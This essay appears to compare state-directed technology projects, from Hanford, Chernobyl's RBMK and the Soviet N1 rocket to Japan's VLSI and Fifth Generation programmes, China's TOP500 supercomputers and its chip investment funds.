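The United States also traded safety for speed at Hanford, in Washington State, where it made its plutonium. Because the army wanted plutonium quickly, operators in the first years dissolved fuel before its short-lived radioactivity had died away. As a result, Hanford released almost 700,000 curies of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, between the end of 1944 and 1947. In December 1949 it released about 8,000 more on purpose, in an experiment meant to help detect Soviet plutonium plants. The public learned of this in 1986. The historian Kate Brown estimates that Hanford and Mayak each released at least 200 million curies over four decades, including what they put into the ground.

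Hanford employees received an average of about 30 millisieverts of external radiation over their careers. The average worker at Mayak's first reactor received that much in under two weeks of 1949. The Americans also built 64 underground waste tanks at Hanford during the war and still delivered plutonium on time, although they had far more steel and machinery than Beria did. Many of those tanks later leaked.

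Caution even saved time at Hanford. DuPont, the chemical company that built the first reactor there, gave it 2,004 fuel tubes, though the physicists had asked for about 1,500. Soon after the reactor started in September 1944, it shut down because xenon, a by-product, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. The operators overcame the xenon by loading the spare tubes. Without the spares, they would probably have had to rebuild the reactor.

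Soviet secrecy and prison labour made the harm worse, but secrecy and haste also led to accidents in other countries. On 11 September 1957, eighteen days before the Mayak explosion, a fire at the Rocky Flats weapons plant near Denver burned through filters and let plutonium escape. In October a fire broke out in a British plutonium reactor at Windscale, which its operators were running hard to make material for a hydrogen bomb.

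### The RBMK and Chernobyl

The RBMK, the Soviet Union's large power reactor of the 1970s, descended from Mayak's plutonium reactors and had the same chief designer, Nikolai Dollezhal. Both designs use graphite blocks to slow the neutrons so that they split more uranium, and water flowing through tubes to carry off the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so if it boils away, the power rises and more water boils. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, and it was strong in the RBMK, especially at low power.

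The control rods also had a fault. Each rod had a length of graphite below its neutron-absorbing part. When an operator inserted a fully withdrawn rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so an emergency stop could raise the power there for a few seconds. The rods took about 18 seconds to insert fully.

Soviet specialists knew about both faults. In November 1975 a local power surge in the core of the Leningrad plant's first reactor ruined a fuel channel and released radioactivity outside. Investigators recommended changes, but the industry made only some of them and told operators at other plants little about what had happened. In 1983 tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed the effect of the graphite tips. The designers wrote to the other plants and promised restrictions, but these never appeared in the operating instructions.

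On 26 April 1986 the crew at Chernobyl's fourth reactor was testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. They ran the reactor at under a third of the planned power, with nearly all the control rods out, and then pressed the emergency stop. The power surged and the reactor exploded. Thirty people died within a few months, two of them that night. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed, and other estimates are much higher.

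In 1986 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers accepted the Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident, which blamed the operators. After a Soviet commission reported in 1991 that the reactor's design was at fault, the advisers revised their view and gave more weight to the control rods, the void coefficient and the industry's failure to act on its own warnings. They still faulted the crew, who had broken some, but not all, of the rules Moscow cited.

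The RBMK's design saved the Soviet Union time because it had no giant steel pressure vessel, which few Soviet factories could make, and no full containment building. By 1986 fifteen were running. But neglecting the known faults gained almost nothing. Within a few years of the Chernobyl accident, engineers had fitted the surviving reactors with extra absorbers, more highly enriched fuel and better control rods, and most stayed in service. Medvedev also held that managers had accepted Chernobyl's fourth reactor in December 1983 without completing the turbine test, to meet a year-end deadline. If so, accepting it early gained them a few months of electricity.

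In this case, the harm affected the project as well as people. Only two more RBMKs entered service, and the government abandoned many other planned reactors. The United States also had a large graphite reactor without full containment, Hanford's N reactor. It shut the reactor down for safety work in January 1987 and never restarted it.

### The N1

The Soviet leadership decided in August 1964 to land a cosmonaut on the Moon, more than three years after President Kennedy had set the same goal for the United States. Siddiqi (2004), in *A secret uncovered*, describes finding the decree in a Moscow archive. The mission depended on the N1, a rocket about as large as the American Saturn V. Sergei Korolev, who had launched Sputnik, led the bureau that designed it.

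Korolev had already lost the country's best engine designer, Valentin Glushko. Korolev wanted to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, which would lift more. Glushko wanted toxic propellants that could sit in a rocket for months, because the army needed them for its missiles. In July 1962 a commission under Keldysh sided with Korolev, and Glushko refused to take part. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to reconcile the two men by inviting them and their wives to his country house, but failed. The engine work went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who built aircraft engines and had never flown a rocket engine.

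Glushko kept his bureau and went on lobbying against the N1, whereas Beria had dismissed the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa for less. More than 500 organisations were working on the rocket when the government paid Glushko and another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, to develop a rival. It did not drop the rival until 1968. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, said in 1965 that the armed forces could not afford Moon flights. Siddiqi describes officials who lacked the expertise to judge between designers and were afraid to offend their patrons.

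There was also too little money. NASA's *Challenge to Apollo*, a history of the Soviet space programme, estimates that space took about 1.25% of Soviet output in 1966–70, nearly twice the American share but less in dollars. The N1 and its lunar craft got about a fifth of that spending, some $4.8 billion. Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed the space industry's main research institute, thought the work required 2 to 2.5 times the industry's capacity.

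The N1's first stage was too big to move by rail, so workers assembled it at the launch site. To economize, the program did not build a test stand there, so nobody ever fired the stage's 30 engines together on the ground. Kuznetsov's early engines could be fired only once, so engineers tested two from each batch of six and flew the other four untested. By contrast, NASA fired complete Saturn V first stages on the ground from 1965, and none of the 13 Saturn Vs it launched exploded.

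RussianSpaceWeb gives the dates of the four N1 launches:

- February 1969: a fire broke out, and the control system shut down the engines after 68.7 seconds.
- July 1969: the rocket fell back and wrecked its launch pad.
- June 1971: it rolled out of control.
- November 1972: it broke up shortly before the first stage had finished its work.

The government cancelled the N1 project in May 1974. RussianSpaceWeb calls the lack of a full ground test fatal to the programme, because only flights could show how the engines behaved together.

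Skipping the test stand saved money and probably allowed an earlier first launch, but that launch came only five months before Americans walked on the Moon. Even if it had gone perfectly, there would have been too little time to test the lander and fly a crew first. The second rocket destroyed its pad, and the third did not fly for almost two years. None of the four carried a crew, so the missing test harmed only the programme. The bomb project had been careless with people, but its engineers tested the bomb for seven months before detonating it, and they faced prison or worse if it failed.

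Kuznetsov's engines were better than their record on the N1 suggests. His bureau kept improving them after the rocket was cancelled, and in 2013 an American company launched its Antares rocket with two that had been in storage for nearly 40 years. Another Antares exploded the next year when a pump in one of the old engines failed, but by then the rocket had flown successfully several times. The engines had probably needed a few more years of ground firing, but Soviet leaders were racing Apollo and thought they could not spare the time.

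## Japan's state-backed chip and computer projects

The Soviet and East German projects ran in economies where a ministry could withhold parts and a failing factory stayed open, so it is hard to tell how much state direction itself was to blame. Japan provides a rough control. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) also picked technologies to promote and brought engineers from rival companies together to work on them. But MITI could only lend money and apply pressure. The companies decided what to make, bought their tools wherever they liked and had to compete with foreign chips even at home, because Japan fully opened its market to them in 1974 under American pressure, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

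Soon after MITI's VLSI project of 1976 to 1980, Japanese companies took over most of the world market for memory chips. MITI's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 and ended with the ministry giving the software away.

### Five rivals in one laboratory

VLSI stands for very large-scale integration, the packing of a hundred thousand or more transistors onto one chip. In the mid-1970s the Japanese press reported that IBM was planning a "future system" built from such chips, to appear by 1980. (IBM had dropped the project in 1975.) *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) traces the Japanese response to politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, who thought the country had too many computer makers to compete with IBM. MITI was sceptical. In 1971 it had pushed six computer makers into three pairs, and the partners had kept competing with each other. The companies also disliked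 the new plan, but it came with money, and Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba joined.

The project cost about 70 billion yen ($288 million) over four years. The government supplied 30 billion yen as interest-free loans, and the five companies paid the rest. The annual budget was two or three times what they could have spent on chip research by themselves.

About 100 researchers, most of them on loan from the companies, worked in a joint laboratory in a wing of NEC's research centre at Kawasaki. The companies had argued over the site for half a year. According to Sigurdson's *VLSI Revisited* (2004), the laboratory had its own entrance and dining room so that NEC would gain nothing from being next door. The joint laboratory worked on problems shared by all five companies, mainly lithography (the printing of circuit patterns on silicon) and the quality of silicon crystals.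 Work closer to products went to two other laboratories, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and one for NEC and Toshiba. Their staff were scattered among the companies and exchanged little information.

Yasuo Tarui, a government engineer who ran the joint laboratory, thought it succeeded partly because of its narrow choice of research subjects, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. The companies needed about a year to agree on those subjects. Masato Nebashi, the retired MITI official who managed the project, said their meetings looked like a quarrel. He left the research to Tarui and spent much of his time drinking with the researchers and listening to their complaints, which one of them called "management by whisky".

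### What came out of it

By March 1980 the project had built three kinds of electron-beam machine that drew circuit patterns in lines a thousandth of a millimetre wide or less. The researchers had also worked out how traces of carbon and oxygen affect silicon. They applied for more than a thousand patents, and 16% of the applications named inventors from different companies.

Sakakibara cites an estimate that a quarter to a third of the project's money went to the United States for the best chipmaking and testing equipment available. Japanese engineers could call the suppliers for help, while East Germany had to smuggle such machines and run them without the makers' support. Japanese suppliers soon caught up, and the foreign share of Japan's chipmaking equipment purchases fell from 70–80% in the project's first years to about half in 1980.

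MITI's successor, METI, reports that Japan's share of the world semiconductor market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. At one point in the 1980s, Japanese companies supplied about 90% of the world's 256-kilobit memory chips, which East Germany could make only at around 30 times the world price. METI also reports that products using the project's results had sales of more than 2.2 trillion yen over the five years from 1983, about 30 times the project's cost. These sales are weak evidence of the project's effect, because the companies would have sold many chips without it.

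### How much the project caused

The joint laboratory devoted three of its six teams to fine patterning because many engineers expected ordinary optical lithography, which prints with light, to reach its limits in the 1980s. Optical lithography did not reach its limits then. Engineers kept refining the machines and chipmakers kept using them, so the project's most impressive equipment was not the reason Japanese memory chips were cheap.

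Sigurdson also reports that some company insiders think only the equipment makers benefited. They say the companies joined because MITI was offering money, and that the companies' business departments took little interest in the laboratory. The project also neglected microprocessors and software, in which American companies later recovered their lead. Sigurdson has little doubt that the project gave the industry a tremendous boost, but he also credits the companies' strict quality control, which gave them high yields, and their size. As general electrical manufacturers, they could pay for new chip factories with earnings from other goods.

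Another public programme may deserve part of the credit. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan says that a project at NTT, the national telephone company, led the development of the type of memory chip that became the industry's mainstay.

The size of the subsidy is also easy to exaggerate. METI estimates that government support was at most 0.3–0.5% of the five companies' sales between 1973 and 1984, a smaller share than Chinese chip companies have received recently. But those sales included everything from computers to heavy electrical equipment, so this measure understates the aid's importance to the chip divisions. Sigurdson puts the project's research money at a more significant 3–4% of the companies' semiconductor sales in the early years.

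Later events suggest that the joint laboratory was not the main cause of Japanese chipmakers' success. A speaker at a symposium of the US National Academies said that the companies hardly collaborated at all during the 1980s, when they were most successful. When the industry slumped in the 1990s, the government launched what *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura 2009) calls "an armada of projects" modelled on VLSI. Japanese chipmakers were still struggling against Korean and Taiwanese competitors in the early 2000s.

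Joint research seems to help on average. The economists Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara compared companies' records across many Japanese government-sponsored consortia. *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997) found that companies that took part often spent more on research and got more out of it. Their later paper, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, measured patents before, during and after each consortium. It concluded that consortia do best on basic research and, less certainly, when their members do not compete in the same products. The VLSI companies competed fiercely, so by the second finding their project should have done worse than most. Keeping product design out of the joint laboratory probably reduced the problem.

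The project most likely brought five capable companies to the frontier in manufacturing technique sooner than they would have reached it alone. The companies then won the market by competing with each other on yield and price.

### Machines for logical inference

By 1982 MITI wanted something more original, a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason from stored knowledge. John McCarthy, one of the American founders of AI research, described the project in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) as an attempt to break Japan's habit of copying. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, ran it with engineers on loan from the computer makers. The project cost 54.15 billion yen, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

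ICOT chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules instead of a list of steps. Suppose a program contains the facts that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Carla's parent, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To identify Carla's grandparent, the computer finds the rule that applies, looks up Carla's parent and then looks up Ben's. Each step is a logical inference, and ICOT measured its machines in inferences per second. Larger problems have many branches, which separate processors can search at the same time.

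Ordinary processors ran logic programs slowly because they had to keep checking what type of data they were handling. ICOT's engineers designed processors that labeled each item of data by type and had special instructions for the programs' most common operations. They built single-processor machines and then five models of a parallel inference machine (PIM). *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* lists 512 processors for the largest model and up to 256 each for two others.

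ICOT's machines reached about 150 million inferences a second, exceeding the target of 100 million. ICOT reported that its program for proving mathematical theorems ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one, a very good result for a problem whose branches are hard to predict. A later version settled some open questions in algebra.

### Why ordinary processors won

Feigenbaum co-wrote the 1983 book that presented the Fifth Generation project as a Japanese challenge to the world. His later assessment with Shrobe, *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), praised the programming system but found that the applications had never got beyond demonstrations. The computer makers lost interest because the project produced little that their customers could use and relied on a programming language outside the mainstream.

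Meanwhile, ordinary microprocessors had improved every year. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, mentions the criticism that ICOT had naively tried to leapfrog them. Special hardware keeps its advantage only until general-purpose chips catch up. Microprocessor speeds doubled about every 20 months in those years, so a special design that started out ten times as fast would keep its lead for 3.3 doublings, or about five and a half years, unless its makers kept redesigning it. Makers of ordinary chips could afford new designs because they sold huge numbers of them. ICOT had no such sales, and its project lasted eleven years.

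*What is PIM?*, ICOT's description of the machines, gives the speed of one PIM processor as 300,000 to 600,000 basic steps a second. After the main project ended, ICOT wrote software that translated its programs for ordinary computers. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, reports that the translated programs ran at 3.7 million inferences a second on a workstation from the American company DEC. The two units are roughly equivalent, so by ICOT's own figures one general-purpose processor was about as fast as 6 to 12 of the special ones.

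The special hardware also cut the software off from possible users, because until that translation ICOT's main programs ran only on PIMs, which hardly anyone outside the project had. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, describes a workshop where logic programming specialists, mostly friends of the project, urged MITI to extend it. Most speakers nonetheless thought the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and some called the hardware investment a mistake. Shapiro blamed the lack of convincing applications partly on the "artificial setup" in which ICOT had written them, and thought the people who needed a program should develop it.

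Another evaluator, Warren, objected in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that a ten-year plan for basic research, with fixed phases and hardware deliveries, left no room to change direction. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, disagreed and admired the Japanese for keeping to long-range goals. Persistence produced an unusually complete system, but it also kept ICOT building special processors after the case for them had weakened. A MITI committee concluded that the results were good science but too far from the market for companies to sell within a few years. In a follow-on project, the annual budget fell from 7.2 billion yen in 1991 to 1.3 billion in 1993.

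The project trained many engineers, and about 30 of its researchers moved to major universities. Tick counts this among its successes. The research had some value, but the project failed as an attempt to build frontier computing capability because its machines never came into wide regular use.

### The risk of a single technical bet

| | VLSI project | Fifth Generation project |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1976–80 | 1982–93 |
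| Average annual cost | 17.5 billion yen | 4.9 billion yen |
| Researchers in the central laboratory | about 100 | 40 at first, 90 in 1991 |
| Who needed the results | the members' own chip factories | no customers at the start |

ICOT met its target for speed, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the Fifth Generation's failure, even though the VLSI project had three and a half times as much a year. More money would have bought larger machines that ran the same programs. The VLSI companies already knew that customers wanted denser memory chips and only needed to learn how to make them, while ICOT had to be right about the programming language, the hardware and the demand.

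A simple calculation shows when a single bet makes sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one approach has a 30% chance of success if it gets all the money. If a government divides the money among five independent approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^5

where p is the chance of each approach with a fifth of the money. If p is 10%, the combined chance is 41%, which beats the single bet. Dividing the money is worse only if p falls below about 7%. Concentration is therefore most attractive where small efforts are almost useless, or where somebody has already shown that the design works. Even the Soviet bomb project, which met both conditions, paid for several ways of making its fuel.

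ICOT's five PIM models all ran the same logic language, so all five would fail if programmers stayed with ordinary languages. The VLSI laboratory's heavy investment in electron beams failed, but its member companies were still free to print their chips with light. That freedom also limited the damage from the Fifth Generation, since the computer makers kept selling ordinary machines. The Soviet bloc had no competing companies to fall back on when it chose IBM's architecture for its main family of computers.

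Japan's state-directed projects thus could succeed, but they could also fail at great expense despite the country's market economy. The United States had similar failures. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) describes Tinkertoy, a US Navy programme of the early 1950s that spent about $5 million on shrinking electronic circuits and automating their assembly. It succeeded technically, but new ways of making transistors had made it obsolete by the time it ended. The Army then spent $26 million on another approach, while the Air Force pursued a third.

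The integrated circuit did not fit into any of these programmes. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958 without government funding. The US government helped more as a customer. It bought 48% of all the semiconductors that American companies shipped in 1960. In 1962 NASA and the Air Force chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer and the Minuteman II missile, and those orders moved the chips into large-scale production. The agencies took a considerable risk, but they were buying a working technology that they needed themselves.

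## China's supercomputers

China is the only one-party state that has repeatedly built the world's fastest computer. Tianhe-1A, from the military's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), took first place in November 2010. Chinese machines held first place from June 2013 to the end of 2017, and LineShine, in Shenzhen, regained it in June 2026. State institutes designed most of these machines and public money paid for them, so competition between companies explains less of China's success in supercomputers than of Japan's in memory chips.

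### The Linpack test and the TOP500 list

First place means first on the TOP500, a list published every June and November since 1993, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Operators who choose to take part run a test called Linpack on their own machines and submit the result.

Linpack solves a dense system of linear equations, one in which practically every unknown appears in every equation. Its inventor, the American computer scientist Jack Dongarra (2016), in *The HPL Benchmark*, traces it to an appendix in a 1979 users' guide, which helped people estimate how long a program would take on their computer. A system of n equations needs about

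operations = (2/3) × n³

and each of its n² coefficients takes up eight bytes of memory. Operators usually choose the largest n that fits. LineShine solved 37.6 million equations, which filled about 11 of its 13 petabytes of memory. That took 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or about four and a half hours at 2.2 exaflops.

### Three machines and their chips

| Machine | Reached No. 1 | Linpack speed (petaflops) | Fastest machine outside China | Main processors | Reported cost |
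|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | 2.57 | Jaguar, 1.75 | Intel and Nvidia | $88 million |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | 33.86 | Titan, 17.59 | Intel | 2.4 billion yuan ($390 million) |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | 93.0 | Titan, 17.59 | SW26010 (Chinese) | 1.8 billion yuan ($280 million) |

Tianhe-1A had 14,336 Intel processors and 7,168 Nvidia graphics chips, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2010*, and engineers used it for oil exploration and aircraft design. Tianhe-2 had 80,000 Intel chips and appeared two years ahead of schedule. NUDT supplied its operating system, some auxiliary processors and the network connecting the chips. In *The Tianhe-2 Supercomputer*, Tsay (2013) thought only the network was impressive. American specialists told him that American manufacturers could have built an equally fast machine with enough money.

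Tianhe-2 cost nearly four times as much as the American Titan and was twice as fast. The comparison is a little unfair to Tianhe-2 because Titan was an upgrade of the older Jaguar, but Intel also reportedly gave China a discount of nearly 70%, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*. China's plan for 2011 to 2015 set aside about 4 billion yuan ($650 million) for all supercomputing, with the science ministry paying 60% and local governments the rest. A single advanced chip factory costs several times that amount.

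TaihuLight had no American processors. Each of its 40,960 nodes held one SW26010, a 260-core chip from a design centre in Shanghai. Each chip could perform about 3 trillion operations a second, as many as Intel's comparable chip of the time. TaihuLight was faster than any American machine for about two years, until June 2018.

### The American refusal of 2015

In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply chips for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel told The Register (2015) that it applied and the department refused. In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) extended the restriction to NUDT and three supercomputing centres, requiring suppliers to get a licence to send them any goods subject to US export rules. The department believed that the two Tianhe machines were being used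 for nuclear weapons work.

The dates suggest that the SW26010 was not China's response to the embargo. TaihuLight was in place by the end of 2015. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2016), who helped to run it, report in *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* that they had been writing programs on a pilot system since about the middle of that year. An earlier 16-core chip in the same series had powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, also concluded that the embargo probably made no difference to TaihuLight's timetable.

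The refusal delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade by roughly three years. Its builders had planned to double its peak to 110 petaflops in 2015 by adding more Intel chips. Instead, NUDT had to finish its own accelerator, and the upgraded machine, with a peak of about 100 petaflops, entered the list only in 2018. China kept first place anyway because the state was funding three separate lines of development. Dongarra, in *International HPC Activities*, lists them as the Jiangnan institute's ShenWei chips (the family of the SW26010), NUDT's Tianhe machines, and the work of the manufacturer Sugon with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He also reported that China's planned exascale machine, one able to reach an exaflops, would use no American chips.

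### Machines off the list

The United States restricted Sugon and the Jiangnan institute in June 2019. In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) restricted seven more organisations, including the Shenzhen centre that now houses LineShine. Over the same period China largely withdrew from the TOP500. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* (2026) dates the last Chinese Linpack submission before LineShine to 2019. China had 228 of the 500 machines in November 2019 and 30 in June 2026.

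Chinese engineers meanwhile built at least two exascale machines. Press reports in late 2021 said that Sunway OceanLight, TaihuLight's successor, had reached 1.05 exaflops on Linpack that March, and that NUDT's Tianhe-3 was about as fast. The first American machine to reach an exaflops, Frontier, did so in May 2022, so China was probably first by more than a year, though neither Chinese result appeared on the TOP500 list. Published research supports the claim for OceanLight. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main annual award for scientific work on supercomputers, by simulating a quantum circuit on nearly 42 million of OceanLight's cores. The simulation ran at 1.2 exaflops in single precision, which uses numbers half as long as Linpack's.

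At a conference in June 2026, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's computing centre offered an explanation for China's silence about its supercomputers. He matched Chinese entries on the TOP500 with institutions that Washington had restricted. Lockwood (2026), a supercomputing specialist who attended, took this to mean that the Americans had turned the list into a "hitlist" (*ISC'26 recap*). Lin's match does not prove that the rankings caused the restrictions. The official reason in 2015 was weapons work, and a military university would have attracted attention even without a world record. But a centre that hoped to keep buying American parts had little to gain from publicity.

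The Shenzhen centre was already under restriction when it submitted LineShine, which reached 2.198 exaflops, compared with 1.809 for the American El Capitan. According to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), hardware development began in 2023. LineShine has 45,360 Chinese-designed processors and no graphics chips. Nobody has disclosed who made the processors, and Lockwood suspects that foreign factories helped make them. On 16 November 2026, TOP500 (2026) still ranked LineShine first and reported no other large new Chinese machine.

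Dongarra heard in China that LineShine had no government funding, so its designers felt free to submit it. Lockwood doubts the funding claim because nobody has named another sponsor and the processor is too specialised to find many other buyers. He also heard that the designers had to fight officials for permission. If private money did pay for LineShine, it is weaker evidence than TaihuLight of what a state programme can do.

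### How useful the machines were

Linpack suits machines with fast processors and slow memory, because a processor can fetch a block of numbers and work on it many times before it needs the next. Simulations of weather or oceans usually do very little arithmetic on each number. For any program,

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a second that the memory can deliver. The SW26010 had a peak of 3,060 billion operations a second and a bandwidth of 136.5 billion bytes. To add two long lists of numbers, a chip must move 24 bytes for each addition, since it reads two eight-byte numbers and writes one. The SW26010 could therefore make at most 5.7 billion additions a second, about 0.2% of its peak.

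Another test, HPCG, imitates programs of this kind. TaihuLight reached 0.3% of its peak on it in June 2016 (HPCG, 2016). It ranked behind Tianhe-2 and Japan's K computer, though K had only a ninth of TaihuLight's Linpack speed. LineShine has faster memory for its size and leads the HPCG ranking too, at 22 petaflops. That is only 0.8% of its peak, but El Capitan reaches 0.6%.

Programmers also had to rewrite their software to use most of TaihuLight's cores. Existing programs ran only on the four cores of each chip that managed the other 256. Dongarra describes ten people who reworked a widely used climate model, expanding the code from 20,000 lines to 100,000. Fu and colleagues found that using all the cores made the whole model only about twice as fast. Programs that did more arithmetic on each number fared much better. A simulation of how the grains in a material coarsen ran at nearly 40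 petaflops, about a third of the machine's peak.

That simulation was one of three TaihuLight projects among the six finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize. Another, an atmospheric model, won, and an earthquake simulation on the same machine won the next year. LineShine's users submitted 14 projects for the 2026 awards, and three became finalists for the main prize and three for the climate prize. This work shows that the machines can run demanding scientific programs as well as Linpack, but prizes recognize only a few very good programs, so they don't show how heavily the machines are used day to day.

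The evidence on everyday use is older and less favourable. In 2014 Tianhe-2's electricity cost 400,000 to 600,000 yuan a day, according to Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *China-S&T*, and researchers complained that there was too little software for it. Chi Xuebin, a computing official at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought it was much less useful than American and Japanese machines. Tsay reported that less than 10% of China's supercomputing money went to application software, while the American software budget was about a third the size of the hardware budget. The planners of the Unified System had also favoured processors over everything else their users needed. TaihuLight's centre did somewhat better, with 35 programs running and 20 staff to help users adapt their code within months of the machine's launch.

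### Why China's supercomputers did better than Soviet ones

China did not start from a better position than the Soviet Union. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, put the Elbrus-2, a supercomputer that Lebedev's old institute designed and that dates from the mid-1980s, at 94 megaflops (94 million flops). NUDT's Galaxy-II reached 400 megaflops in 1992, a fifth of the speed of the American Cray-2 seven years earlier. Engineers in both countries hoped to make up for weak processors by connecting many of them.

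Soviet designers had to rely on their own electronics industry. By the 1990s Chinese institutes could buy Western microprocessors, so they could learn to connect and program large machines before they had good chips of their own. When they later designed their own, Chinese factories could make them with imported equipment. Dongarra reports that a Chinese plant made the SW26010 on a 28-nanometre process, which was well behind the best available in 2016. The designers compensated by giving most of the cores very simple circuits.

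Rivalry between state teams helped China, but the Soviet Union also had several institutes building supercomputers. Goodman and colleagues describe a wide range of Soviet designs but few usable machines. The Soviet teams all relied on the same weak chipmakers, so they were likely to fail together. The Chinese teams used chips from different sources, so the American refusal could stop Intel's deliveries to NUDT without affecting the ShenWei designers.

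Concentrating resources also suited the goal, because a country needs only one machine to take first place. To use invented numbers, if a wafer carried 60 chips like the SW26010 and only a third worked, TaihuLight's 40,960 processors would have needed about 2,050 wafers, which a large factory can produce in a few days. A yield that low would ruin a company selling millions of chips, but it matters little when building one machine. The Soviet bloc's mainframe programme never had this advantage, because it had to equip thousands of offices and factories.

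### Linpack speed and AI training

Experts told Reuters (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026) that LineShine's success showed more about China's wish for self-sufficiency than about its position in AI. Linpack requires 64-bit numbers, while AI developers train their models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which need much less circuitry. Graphics chips for AI gain far more speed from shorter numbers than LineShine's processors do. On a version of Linpack that runs mostly in lower precision, LineShine came fourth with 7.9 exaflops, compared with El Capitan's 16.7.

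Eagle, a Microsoft machine with 14,400 Nvidia H100 chips, is seventh on the TOP500, with about a quarter of LineShine's Linpack speed. But its chips have a higher combined peak in 16-bit arithmetic, about 14 exaflops against LineShine's 11. In 2024, American AI companies were running single sites with 100,000 such chips, and most of those sites have never appeared on the TOP500.

LineShine could still train a large model. GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. LineShine would need three weeks to perform that many at its 16-bit peak, or nearly eight weeks at 40% of that speed, and could do little else during the run. An AI company also has to run experiments and serve customers, so it needs far more chips than a record-breaking supercomputer does, and the yield of the factories that make them matters again.

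## China's state funding of chipmaking

A country that can't count on buying AI chips abroad needs factories that can mass-produce them. The Chinese government has funded chip factories since the 1960s, at first with little success. According to *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019), state factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines for 1.3 billion yuan by 1985, but only one plant, in Wuxi, met its targets. An American who visited a Shanghai factory in those years found chips 10 to 15 years out of date and yields as low as 20% to 40%.

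### Projects 908 and 909

In the five-year plan for 1991 to 1995, the government chose Huajing, which ran the Wuxi plant, as its champion. Project 908 gave the company 2 billion yuan (about $377 million) and a partnership with the American company Lucent. Lucent supplied a manufacturing process and a library of ready-made circuit designs, but Huajing's engineers did not know what products to make, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China is still paying the price for squandering its chance*. The project took eight years to go from idea to production, and by then its chips lagged behind the market.

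Project 909, which the State Council approved in March 1996, cost about five times as much and started on time. A new company, Hua Hong, made memory chips in Shanghai with the Japanese company NEC. NEC copied the layout of one of its existing plants and staffed the new one mostly with Japanese engineers. This approach brought chips to market quickly but taught the Chinese side little. World memory prices later fell, and the venture lost 700 million yuan in 2002 alone. Hua Hong then changed partners and became a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.

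The strongest Chinese chipmaker of the next decade grew up outside both projects. A Taiwanese engineer who had worked at Texas Instruments founded SMIC, also in Shanghai, in 2000 with foreign capital. The state helped with five years free of company tax, five more at half the rate, and loans from state banks. VerWey puts SMIC only one to two years behind the leaders in this period, which seems generous. It began making 28-nanometre chips in 2015, four years after Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry. (Such names label a generation of manufacturing and no longer measure any particular part of a chip.)

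### The Big Fund

In 2014 the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually known as the Big Fund, to buy shares in companies throughout the chip industry. The finance ministry held 37% of it, an arm of the China Development Bank 22% and the state tobacco monopoly 11%. Two more rounds followed, and Asia Business Daily's *China Establishes 'Largest Ever' Semiconductor Fund... Countering US Pressure* gives the registered capital of all three rounds.

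| Round | Year | Capital (billion yuan) | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 98.7 | Factories, and purchases of foreign companies |
| Second | 2019 | 204.1 | More weight on equipment and materials |
| Third | 2024 | 344 | Advanced manufacturing, probably including memory for AI chips |

The fund's three rounds total about 647 billion yuan, or some $90 billion. One competitor, TSMC, invested about $41 billion in 2025, so the fund's entire capital would cover a little over two years of investment at that rate. But the fund is only part of the state's funding. By 2017 it had raised about $21 billion, while provinces and cities had raised more than $80 billion for their own chip funds.

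The fund bought into rival chipmakers, designers and toolmakers, much as a government would if it did not know which approach would work, rather than concentrating its resources as the Soviet bomb project did. Bork, in *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry*, calls this a scattergun strategy in which some investments pay off and others do not. A 2015 government plan set a goal for the industry to be one or two generations behind the leaders by 2020 and level with them by 2030. VerWey predicted in 2019 that the effort would not produce a commercially viable industry making advanced chips in competitive volumes. So far he has been right about processors but wrong about memory.

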